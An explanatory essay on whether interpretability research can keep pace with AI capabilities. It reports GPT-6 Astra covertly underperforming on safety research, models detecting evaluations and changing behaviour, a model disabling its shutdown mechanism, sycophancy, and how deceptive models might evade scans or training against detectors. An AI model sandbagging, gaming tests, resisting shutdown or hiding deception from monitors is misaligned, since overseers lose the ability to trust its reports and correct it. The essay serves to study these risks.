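# The race between interpretability and AI capabilities, and whether the lag justifies a halt

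## Why AI models are hard to understand from the inside

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. It mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text, produce more text, and now also carry out long tasks on computers. Nobody designed the inner workings of these models. Their developers can copy, store and inspect every number in a model, but they usually cannot explain why it gave one answer and not another. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that this research was in a race with the growing intelligence of the models, and that it was behind. People have drawn opposite lessons from that lag, and some conclude that developers should stop building more capable models until the research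 catches up.

### How training produces a model

A language model is a very long calculation. The model combines numbers representing the text with billions of others, called parameters or weights, to produce a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

At the start of training, the weights are random, so the model's predictions are useless. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this across a huge amount of text. Later stages adjust the weights in response to other signals, such as a reward for answers that people or automatic graders prefer, but no person chooses the value of an individual weight at any stage.

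In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many laboratories, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that developers need to design only the training program, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Amodei borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, who calls these systems "grown" more than built. A gardener chooses the species, the trellis and the amount of water, which roughly determine where a plant grows but not the position of each leaf.

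In ordinary software, such as a food-delivery app, a feature like tipping the driver exists because a programmer wrote instructions for it, and the programmer can find, read and change them. Nothing in a language model corresponds to those instructions.

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, noticed that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was quietly doing poor work on AI safety research. Engineers would look for the faulty code in a normal program, but OpenAI's staff had to search the model's training history. They found several possible causes, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026). The shortfall was close to zero early in reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model with rewards, and grew as that stage went on. One automatic grader showed some preference for covert underperformance in certain tests. Subtracting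 the weight changes from one dataset made the shortfall disappear, but none of these findings established the cause.

A model's *capabilities* are what it can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. In the same case, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. It had the ability to do the work in both versions but was less disposed to use it in the safety version.

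Researchers also have to discover what a model can do, because its capabilities come from training and no specification lists them. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters, "As the models become more capable, understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

### One answer from the inside: Dallas, Texas, Austin

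Suppose a model is given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and continues with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it may have memorised a nearly identical sentence from its training data. Both would produce "Austin", so we can't tell from the output which it did.

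The model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input, can settle it at least in part. Activations are new for every prompt, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Gemma 3 4B, for example, a small model from Google that anyone can download, has 34 layers, or successive stages of calculation. For each token, it keeps a running list of 2,560 numbers, and every layer adds to them. A prompt of twelve tokens therefore produces more than a million activations in those running lists alone. The layers also contain thousands of *neurons*, small units that loosely resemble brain cells and each combine many incoming numbers into one outgoing number.

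Researchers cannot understand a model from a million raw numbers alone, so they look for *features*, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts people can recognise, such as "Texas" or "capital city". They then look for *circuits*, which are groups of features or neurons that interact to carry out a step of the computation. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer models by identifying these pieces and working out how they fit together.

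Amodei's example of a circuit, the Dallas question, comes from an experiment by his company's researchers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, arrived at "Austin". They found that features for Dallas switched on features for Texas, which then combined with features for "capital" to push the model towards "Austin". So the model did take two steps, though it also used a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The researchers stress that their diagram considerably simplifies the real mechanism.

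A diagram like this is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the features and observing the effect. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, the features for naming a capital changed little, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. They then turned the Texas features down and the California features up, and the model answered "Sacramento".

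*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found the same chain in Gemma with a different technique, which translates the running list at each layer into the words it most strongly points towards. At the word "Dallas", "Texas" is among the leading candidates from layer 6. At the final word of the prompt, "Texas" reaches the top five at layer 23 and "Austin" three layers later. Replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas", in layer 21, turned a 92% probability of "Austin" into an 89% probability of "Sacramento". The same replacement at the final word made the model answer "California" instead of naming a capital. "Texas" was readable at that position, but the model was not using it there to work out the answer, so finding a concept inside a model does not show what the concept does.

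### Why one neuron rarely stands for one thing

A model such as Gemma would be easier to understand if it had a neuron that responded only to Texas. Early researchers hoped to find neurons like that, and in image models they did find some that responded to one recognisable thing, such as a car or a wheel. Language models turned out to be much messier. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web-page requests and Korean text. Image models have such neurons too, including one that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. These neurons are called *polysemantic*, meaning that they have several meanings. Knowing that one of them is active does not tell a researcher which meaning applies.

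The leading explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, according to which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. The overlap causes some interference, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

A toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten shows how a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons. In a model with three neurons, 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but a hundred form 4,950. However, if a text mentions both a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, and "bread" seems to be present as well. Such collisions are rare enough to tolerate because most texts involve only a tiny fraction of the concepts a model has learned.

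In real networks the combinations are matters of degree, and each feature is easier to picture as a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles need only be *nearly* right, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks use this extra room in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

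Those were tiny networks trained on artificial data, and Bricken and colleagues treat superposition as only one potential cause of polysemantic neurons. Still, the hypothesis would explain why a developer can read every activation and recognise almost nothing. The concepts may well be there, spread across many neurons, but the developer has no list of which combinations represent which concepts.

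### Looking inside and looking at behaviour

*White-box* methods inspect a model's activations or weights, while *black-box* methods read only its outputs. Most testing of AI models is black-box. Testers ask questions or set tasks and grade the responses.

A model's outputs include its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. This text is often informative, but it can differ from the underlying computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit exactly. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The mismatch does not suggest deceit, since Claude had probably learned to explain sums from explanations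 that people wrote and had learned to do them in some other way.

Zahedi and colleagues found a related mismatch in Gemma when they had it reason step by step. For about nine in ten of the simple factual questions it answered correctly, the answer was already the top candidate inside the model before it had written any reasoning. The share was around 40% for questions needing two facts, and 7% or less for puzzles about putting objects in order. The experiment shows that an answer can form before the model writes out its steps, but not that the model relied on that early answer.

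Testers can find many faults in a model without looking inside it. A model that is bad at arithmetic, for example, will get sums wrong. Testers have more trouble when good behaviour has two possible explanations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, which looked exactly like seeking the coin as long as the coin stayed there.

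Testers could expose that program by moving the coin. A deceptive model is harder to expose because it would behave well whenever it detected a test. Amodei compares testing a model for deception by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He thinks one can learn something from how a person answers, but he considers the method obviously unreliable.

Passing a test can be weak evidence that a model is honest. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that an honest model always passes. If a deceptive model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is deceptive to about 1%. But if a deceptive model recognises most tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9.5%. Running more tests of the same sort helps little, because a model that recognised the first will probably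 recognise the others.

How far this applies depends on whether models can recognise tests, and increasingly they can. Some now distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Astra's chain of thought mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor's had. The newsletter Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this undercut its tests. OpenAI then found even more signs of this awareness in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

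Black-box methods did catch Astra's poor work on safety research. OpenAI's paired tasks, which are about as good as behavioural evidence gets, left little doubt that a gap existed but could not show why. In most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to the OpenAI account that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI thought the model more likely treated the tasks as dubious without openly refusing them, a simpler explanation than strategic sabotage. But OpenAI could not fully rule out a motive that never appeared in the written reasoning.

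The uncertainty also makes it harder for people who suspect the worst to prove their case. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that researchers had never caught a model "red-handed" in a power-hungry or deceitful thought. The case for such dangers therefore rested, he said, on theoretical arguments, which some people found thoroughly convincing and others laughable. He could sympathise with both reactions.

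## The 2025 claim of a race between interpretability and model intelligence

Amodei thought that better interpretability tools could settle such disputes, and his essay is about whether they will come soon enough. He published it on 24 April 2025, four weeks after Anthropic announced the research behind the Dallas example. Much of his optimism is based on that research, which the company's researchers called a fundamental breakthrough, according to Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*.

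### The argument of the essay

Amodei begins with the harms of opacity. Developers who can't see how a model works can't predict when it will misbehave, so they struggle to rule misbehaviour out. They also struggle to prevent misuse, because they can find *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, only by trial and error. Amodei thinks that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Opacity also limits commercial use. For example, where the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, they can't leave those decisions to a model that nobody can explain.

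He calls many of AI's risks "ultimately consequences of this opacity", which slightly overstates the connection. A perfectly transparent model could still be misaligned or help someone build a weapon, but transparency would give people the chance to notice beforehand.

Amodei then argues that the problem has become solvable. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace circuits. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams identified it, some of them using interpretability tools. Amodei points out that a year earlier nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts in it.

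The essay became famous for his admission that AI as a whole "is further ahead than our efforts at interpretability" and is advancing very quickly. He concludes that interpretability must move fast to mature in time to matter. His proposals for speeding it up include more researchers, disclosure rules and export controls on chips. He does not propose stopping AI, whose progress he considers unstoppable.

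### Three dates and two targets

Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability, on its current course, will become a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. But he thinks powerful AI, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. His company, Anthropic, aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

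Amodei's goal for 2027 is more modest than the full MRI, though the two are easily confused. Gülen (2025) covered the essay under the headline *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, which suggests a complete understanding of how models work, but Amodei did not promise that by 2027.

The MRI he has in mind would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. It would also map the model's overall strengths and weaknesses, and it would work on "even very advanced AI". Developers would use it as doctors use a scan, first to diagnose a problem and then to check whether the treatment is working.

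The 2027 goal covers only detection, and only of *most* problems. If a model had 100 faults, a tool that reliably found 90 of them would meet the goal even if it missed a tendency to deceive. The two dates also differ in commitment, since 5 to 10 years is a forecast that Amodei would bet on, whereas a company can set itself a goal that it has a fair chance of missing. Amodei doesn't explain how the two fit together, but the word "most" suggests that 2027 isn't just an optimistic date for the same tool.

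### Working out the gap

Let T_I be the date when a true MRI for AI exists, and T_C the date when powerful AI exists. Interpretability matures in time only if

T_I ≤ T_C.

Amodei doesn't use this notation, but he worries that if T_I is later than T_C, people will have powerful AI for T_I − T_C years without a reliable way to examine it.

Counted from 2025, "5-10 years" puts T_I between 2030 and 2035, and Amodei's dates for powerful AI put T_C at 2026 or 2027. The scan would therefore arrive between 3 years (2030 − 2027) and 9 years (2035 − 2026) after powerful AI. The table also includes the gap for the more modest 2027 goal.

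| What interpretability achieves, and when | Powerful AI in 2026 | Powerful AI in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects most problems, 2027 | 1 year | none |
| True MRI for AI, 2030 | 4 years | 3 years |
| True MRI for AI, 2035 | 9 years | 8 years |

The size of the lag therefore depends on which tool one thinks is needed. If detecting most problems is enough, Anthropic planned to be on time or a year late. If the full MRI is necessary, Amodei's dates put it at least three years behind.

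However, these dates are less certain than the subtraction implies. "Within" 5 to 10 years makes 2030 and 2035 upper bounds on T_I, while "as soon as" 2026 or 2027 makes those years the earliest dates for T_C. Both phrases push the calculated gap upwards. The gap is 3 to 9 years if interpretability takes all the time Amodei allowed it and powerful AI comes as early as he feared. Someone could accept his whole forecast, expect the MRI in 2029 and powerful AI in 2031, and see no gap.

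Amodei seems to have had a smaller gap in mind. He writes that a one- or two-year lead over China could determine whether the MRI works in time, if democracies used part of that lead for interpretability. But the smallest gap for the true MRI is three years, so even a two-year lead would not close it. His remark makes sense only if he thought the real gap might well be narrower, or that extra effort would also bring T_I forward.

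### Why Amodei says it is "not an all-or-nothing matter"

A scan that arrives even a month late fails the timing condition, but Amodei doesn't treat progress as all-or-nothing. He writes that every advance in interpretability adds to people's ability to look inside models and diagnose their problems, and so makes it more likely that powerful AI goes well. The Federation of American Scientists quotes this point with approval in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*.

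A scan could be worth having even if it fell short of the MRI that Amodei hopes for. In the earlier example, a model that had passed a behavioural test still had about a 9.5% chance of being deceptive. Suppose it then gets a clean result from a scan that clears every honest model but misses half of the deceptive ones. The chance of deception falls to about 5%. If the scan misses only one deceptive model in ten, the chance falls to about 1%. Both figures assume that deceptive models that pass the test are no more likely than other deceptive models to pass the scan.

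Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of partial knowledge. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, gives the example of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. That should help people "muddle through" if they use other techniques to fill the gaps. The loss is small if the missing concepts are a random sample, but 90% could be close to useless if the missing concepts are the ones that matter for deception.

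A developer also has to decide whether to release a model. The evidence can improve by degrees, but it has to be good enough for that yes-or-no decision. A 5% chance of deception that is tolerable in a chatbot may not be tolerable in a system that runs a power grid. So Amodei is right that a partial scan has value, but the timing condition still applies wherever the stakes call for more than a partial scan.

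### Is it really a race?

"Race" gets across that the order of arrival matters. In other respects the comparison is loose.

There is no agreed way to measure progress in interpretability, whereas developers can roughly compare models' capabilities using scores on coding or mathematics tests. The obvious measure is the number of features found, but this count is meaningful only if the model really uses those features. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million features would be at most 3% of the total.

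Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had raised this difficulty a month before the essay, when writing about sparse autoencoders, the tools Anthropic used to find its 30 million features. Researchers have no list of a model's true features to check the results against, and the group was unsure whether "true concepts" exist. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same problem almost a year later.

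Researchers can measure how accurately a tool such as a sparse autoencoder reproduces a model's activations. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and saw their reconstruction error shrink. But in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team could not say what a smaller error meant or how small it would have to be. The team now prefers to judge methods by whether they help with a concrete task, such as discovering a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. This is a better test of progress, but it gives a separate score for each task and no measure of overall progress.

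The finish line is just as unclear. Amodei describes powerful AI vividly, but models may approach his threshold gradually and unevenly. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as able as people across most fields) as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". On that view, T_C spans years, and part of the gap may open well before people agree that powerful AI has arrived.

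Interpretability research also has a moving target. An MRI for AI has to work on the models that exist when it is ready, and each new generation may be harder to interpret than the last. If researchers built a perfect tool for interpreting the models of 2025, they would not have won the race by 2030 unless it also worked on the models of 2030.

Interpretability research can also speed up capabilities. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists cases in which it led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, small circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, helped researchers improve an alternative type of language model. *Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety*, an older post based on a talk at MIT, goes further and predicts that most mechanistic interpretability will advance capabilities rather than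 oversight. Potts's examples show that the effect is real, but not that it is large enough to cancel the safety benefit.

More capable AI could also help interpretability. Nanda thinks it reasonably likely that AI systems will do huge amounts of research before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, though he finds it hard to predict what they would achieve. If powerful AI arrives before the MRI, it might therefore produce one soon afterwards, leaving a gap of months instead of years. But people would then be relying on models they could not yet examine to build the tool for examining them.

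### What other developers said in 2025

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's safety plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in the same month as Amodei's essay, and give much the same account of the state of interpretability. They call it "still quite nascent" and write that developers cannot yet use it to check for models that only appear aligned. They add that developers would need high confidence in its results to make it a major part of the case for a model's safety, and that it "currently seems very far" from providing that.

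Their timeline also overlaps with Amodei's. They are highly uncertain, but they find it plausible that AI systems will match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030.

They differ over how much depends on interpretability. Shah and colleagues call it an "enabler", which would strengthen other safeguards. Their main plan is to train models under good supervision and, in case that fails, to monitor them and restrict their access as one would with an untrustworthy employee. Because time may be short, they want an "anytime" approach, consisting mostly of measures developers could apply quickly to models built in the current way. They give no date by which interpretability must be ready. They do write about races, but between companies that might neglect safety to keep up with one another.

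OpenAI put even less weight on interpretability. *How we think about safety and alignment* covers layered defences, learning from deployment and methods that improve as models do, but doesn't mention interpretability. In November 2025 OpenAI published *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, which reports an attempt to train small models that are easier to understand. OpenAI considered reading the chain of thought already useful, but too brittle to rely on fully. It described mechanistic interpretability as "less immediately useful" so far, and the new work as "a very ambitious bet" with a long way to go.

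OpenAI did give dates for capabilities in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Its internal targets were an AI research intern by September 2026 and an AI researcher by March 2028, though it said these might be completely wrong. According to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, OpenAI named value alignment, or what an AI fundamentally cares about, as the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence. The targets are something like a T_C, but OpenAI had no T_I.

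The three companies thus agreed in 2025 that interpretability was immature, so advocates of a halt can cite all three on the lag. But they can cite only Amodei for the race between interpretability and model intelligence, the 5-to-10-year bet and the 2027 goal.

The wording has since spread, mostly through journalists. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes AI's creators in a headline as racing to understand their creations. OpenAI's Pachocki came closer to Amodei's worry in September 2026, when he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But he was writing about alignment and monitoring in general, and interpretability is only a part of that.

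### Early reactions

The harshest reply, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), came three weeks after the essay. In it, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the returns from more than a decade of research have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources. They doubt that anyone could compress a model that fills terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Any explanation that short would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

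That is a good argument against reverse-engineering a whole model but a weaker one against a check-up, because a doctor can find a tumour without explaining the brain. Hendrycks and Hiscott partly concede this when they use Amodei's MRI analogy against him. They point out that a real MRI shows which regions of a brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. They agree that an "MRI for AI" would be useful and expect it to come from studying broad patterns of activity, not individual circuits. They disagree with Amodei largely about which research will produce T_I.

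Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, questioned whether safety depends on T_I. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, he said interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Developers can filter a model's answers without examining its internals, and people judge most technologies by whether they work reliably. Kapoor also separates a model's capability from its power, which depends on what people connect it to. If he is right, the date that matters is when people give very capable models wide access to the world, and people have some control over that date. But filters and reliability tests assess only behaviour, so they are weakest against a model that behaves well until it has the access it needs.

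As of August 2025, Potts, who works on interpretability and is fond of it, could not name a clear success for it in AI safety. He cites a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the fault. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

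Nanda responded, in a personal capacity, with *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He argues that people who reject behavioural tests because a clever model could fool them rarely hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, and superposition makes it hard to be confident that they have missed nothing. He expects neither approach to become highly reliable against superintelligence without a breakthrough, and recommends combining them so that one may catch what the other misses. He first presented the post as a rebuttal of the idea that interpretability is the *only* reliable path, but later corrected it because Amodei had not claimed that.

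It is hard to tell how much Nanda and Amodei still disagree. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that human researchers will ever reach T_I on their own if that is the standard. Amodei asks for "a high probability" of finding problems but gives no figure. A scan that caught 90% of deceptive models could satisfy him, but if it were the only safeguard, it would miss a hundred times as many as Nanda's standard allows.

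## What a reliable scan of an AI model would have to show

A scan needs more than a high catch rate to be reliable. A smoke alarm that never stopped ringing would catch every fire. There is no agreed standard, and in 2025 Amodei opposed laws requiring companies to scan their models partly because it wasn't clear what such a law should ask for. But a developer who wanted to stake a release on the result would need a scan that meets at least five requirements:

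- It examines enough of the model's computation that a dangerous aim is unlikely to sit in a part nobody looked at.
- It rarely misses a problem that exists.
- It rarely raises an alarm about a model that has no such problem.
- It still works on models more capable than the ones its makers tested it on.
- It is independent of training, so that a model can't pass just because training taught it to.

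### What a clean result and an alarm are worth

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden aim, and that a scan catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how many models have such aims or how often a mature scan would catch them.

| Result of the scan | Models with a dangerous aim | Models without one | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
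|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 45 | about 68% |
| Clean | 5 | 855 | about 0.6% |

A clean result lowers the risk from 10% to about 0.6%. An alarm raises it to about 68%, so nearly a third of the flagged models are harmless. But if the scan catches only half of the dangerous models, it clears 50 of them along with the same 855 harmless ones. A clean result then only lowers the risk from 10% to about 5.5%.

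More generally, let *p* be the share of models with a dangerous aim, *m* the share of those that the scan misses, and *f* the share of harmless models that it flags. The risk that remains after a clean result is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

When *p* and *m* are small, this risk is almost proportional to *m*, and the false alarm rate *f* barely affects it. If *f* rose from 5% to 20% in the first example, a clean result would still leave a risk of only 0.7%, but just 35% of alarms would be correct. Alarms also become less reliable as the problem becomes rarer. If only one model in 100 had a dangerous aim, about 16% of the original scan's alarms would be correct, and a developer who had investigated five false alarms in a row might not investigate the sixth carefully.

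A scan that checks many things at once can easily produce false alarms. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake with features. If a scan checked 30 million features for signs of deception, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident, about 30 would match even in an honest model.

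Tools that alter a model can also mislead investigators by making it confess to faults it does not have. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with known hidden behaviours and gave an AI investigator various tools for discovering them. When one tool pushed the models' activations in the direction of honesty, they often made false confessions, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them. It identified the real behaviour in about 22% of attempts with this tool, compared with about 36% when it could only chat with the models.

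### Finding one fault is easier than ruling out all of them

The first requirement is coverage, the share of the model that researchers understand, and it matters much more for a clean result than for an alarm. If researchers find a plan for sabotage, the finding stands even if they understand only 5% of the model. If they understand 95% and find nothing, there could still be a plan in the other 5%.

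Nanda's team at Google DeepMind aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". To incriminate a model, researchers need enough evidence for a specific explanation of a specific incident, whereas to exonerate it universally they would have to show that it has no dangerous aim at all, including in situations nobody has tried. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at being complete or precise, which makes it much better suited to incrimination.

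The team's example is a model that introduces a security hole into the code that monitors it. The behaviour is the same whether the model was scheming or merely confused, so the developer needs to know what caused it. Scheming should lead the developer to raise the alarm and make sweeping changes, while confusion would only require fixing the fault.

Researchers can also rule out a specific suspicion about a model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda describes a Palisade Research demonstration in which a model was given ten easy maths problems. Partway through, it learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Sen Rajamanoharan read the chain of thought and found that the model seemed to interpret its instructions as requiring it to finish the problems.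 To test this, he told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. It then stopped resisting, even when told that its operators would delete it and replace it with a better model after the task.

That is strong evidence about one behaviour in one setting, and the researchers got it without looking at the model's activations. It does not show that the model would accept being shut down in all other settings. Nanda wants his team to report when an alarming demonstration turns out to be harmless, so that decision-makers believe the team's warnings about real dangers.

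Narrow incrimination would also be useful to people who want AI development to slow or pause. Google DeepMind's team points out that rigorous evidence would help people respond properly to a warning shot, though it would not be enough. Amodei considers interpretability the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. But evidence from inside a model, such as a feature labelled "deception", is harder to explain to a minister than visible damage such as a deleted database, and one commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* doubts it would convince anyone who had not seen the model misbehave.

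### Why Nanda doubts that any scan will be highly reliable

Nanda no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Its appeal is that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear but would seem to have more trouble faking its thoughts. He now thinks this argument underestimates how hard it is to prove that a model isn't deceptive. Researchers who find no circuit for deception may have missed it, and he doesn't know whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure.

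Researchers also don't know exactly what they are looking for. A model might have a distinct feature that means "I'm lying to you", or its deception might emerge from many simple rules of thumb, none of which looks suspicious by itself. Nanda expects any list of a model's concepts to be a noisy, partial approximation. An approximate feature for refusal is good enough to predict whether a model will refuse a request, but the errors will matter in more demanding uses. And when a model says something false, researchers often can't tell whether it was lying or mistaken, so they lack confirmed examples of lying to test their tools on.

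A reliable scan would also have to work on new models. Nanda expects some general findings to carry over, such as models' tendency to represent concepts as directions in their activations, but he would not be surprised if deception looked meaningfully different in a model that reasons at length before answering. In the comments on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reader asked about probes, simple detectors for a single concept in the activations, which had detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy in one experiment. Nanda replied that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

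Another commenter suggested a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. That would work in principle, but a reply pointed out that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they describe. Researchers may also think they understand a part when its exact numerical values carry information they have overlooked. The suggestion might become practical one day, but it requires a more complete understanding of models than researchers now have.

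Nanda is less certain than his title suggests. He calls his prediction a very strong statement about future research, says he isn't that confident in it, and excludes research done by advanced AI systems. He doesn't think any other method could guarantee that a neural network isn't deceptive either, and compares such a guarantee to one that a particular person will never betray you.

He still thinks that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. Interpretability could detect when a model internally represents a situation as a test, or even suppress that representation so that the test works again. It could also help explain suspicious incidents, and probes that need little compute could watch for harmful requests. Interpretability adds more to behavioural tests when the two methods make different mistakes. If two checks each miss half of the dangerous models and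 their misses are unrelated, a quarter of those models get past both, but if both checks miss the same models, the second adds nothing.

Much of this value would come before superintelligence. Nanda expects early transformative systems to be far easier to evaluate and control than superintelligent ones, though still very dangerous if nobody checks them. He says interpretability is "probably not my first choice" for those systems and considers monitoring the chain of thought an easier win. He used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal".

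### Keeping the scan out of training

All these estimates assume that nobody has taught the model to pass the scan. Ordinary tests have a similar problem, so machine-learning researchers measure a model's performance on a test set, a group of examples they keep out of training. If those examples leak into training, a high score may only show that the model has learned the answers.

In a footnote to his essay, Amodei proposes using interpretability as the test set for alignment. Developers would use other methods to make a model behave well, such as rewarding answers that people prefer, and then use interpretability to check independently whether those methods had worked. He therefore thinks developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on the output of interpretability tools.

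Suppose a detector responds to a pattern associated with deception, and a training program penalises the model whenever the detector responds. The model can avoid the penalty by ceasing to be deceptive or by representing its deception in a form that the detector misses. The training program adjusts the weights towards whatever lowers the penalty, whether or not the resulting model is honest. In the worst case, every model in the earlier example would pass, 100 of them would still have a dangerous aim, and a clean result would leave the risk at 10%. The developer would also have lost the tool that could have revealed this.

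Amodei's second warning is about using the scan too often, even without training on it directly. Suppose a developer scans a model, changes the training after each alarm, and releases the model after the first clean result. In the example, a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing any one scan. If each change gives it a fresh 5% chance but leaves its aim intact, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Nearly every harmless model would also pass. The risk after a clean result would then be about 4.3% instead of 0.6%, even though the scan was just as accurate. In practice, changes to training might remove the aim, but the developer could not tell from the scan alone whether they had.

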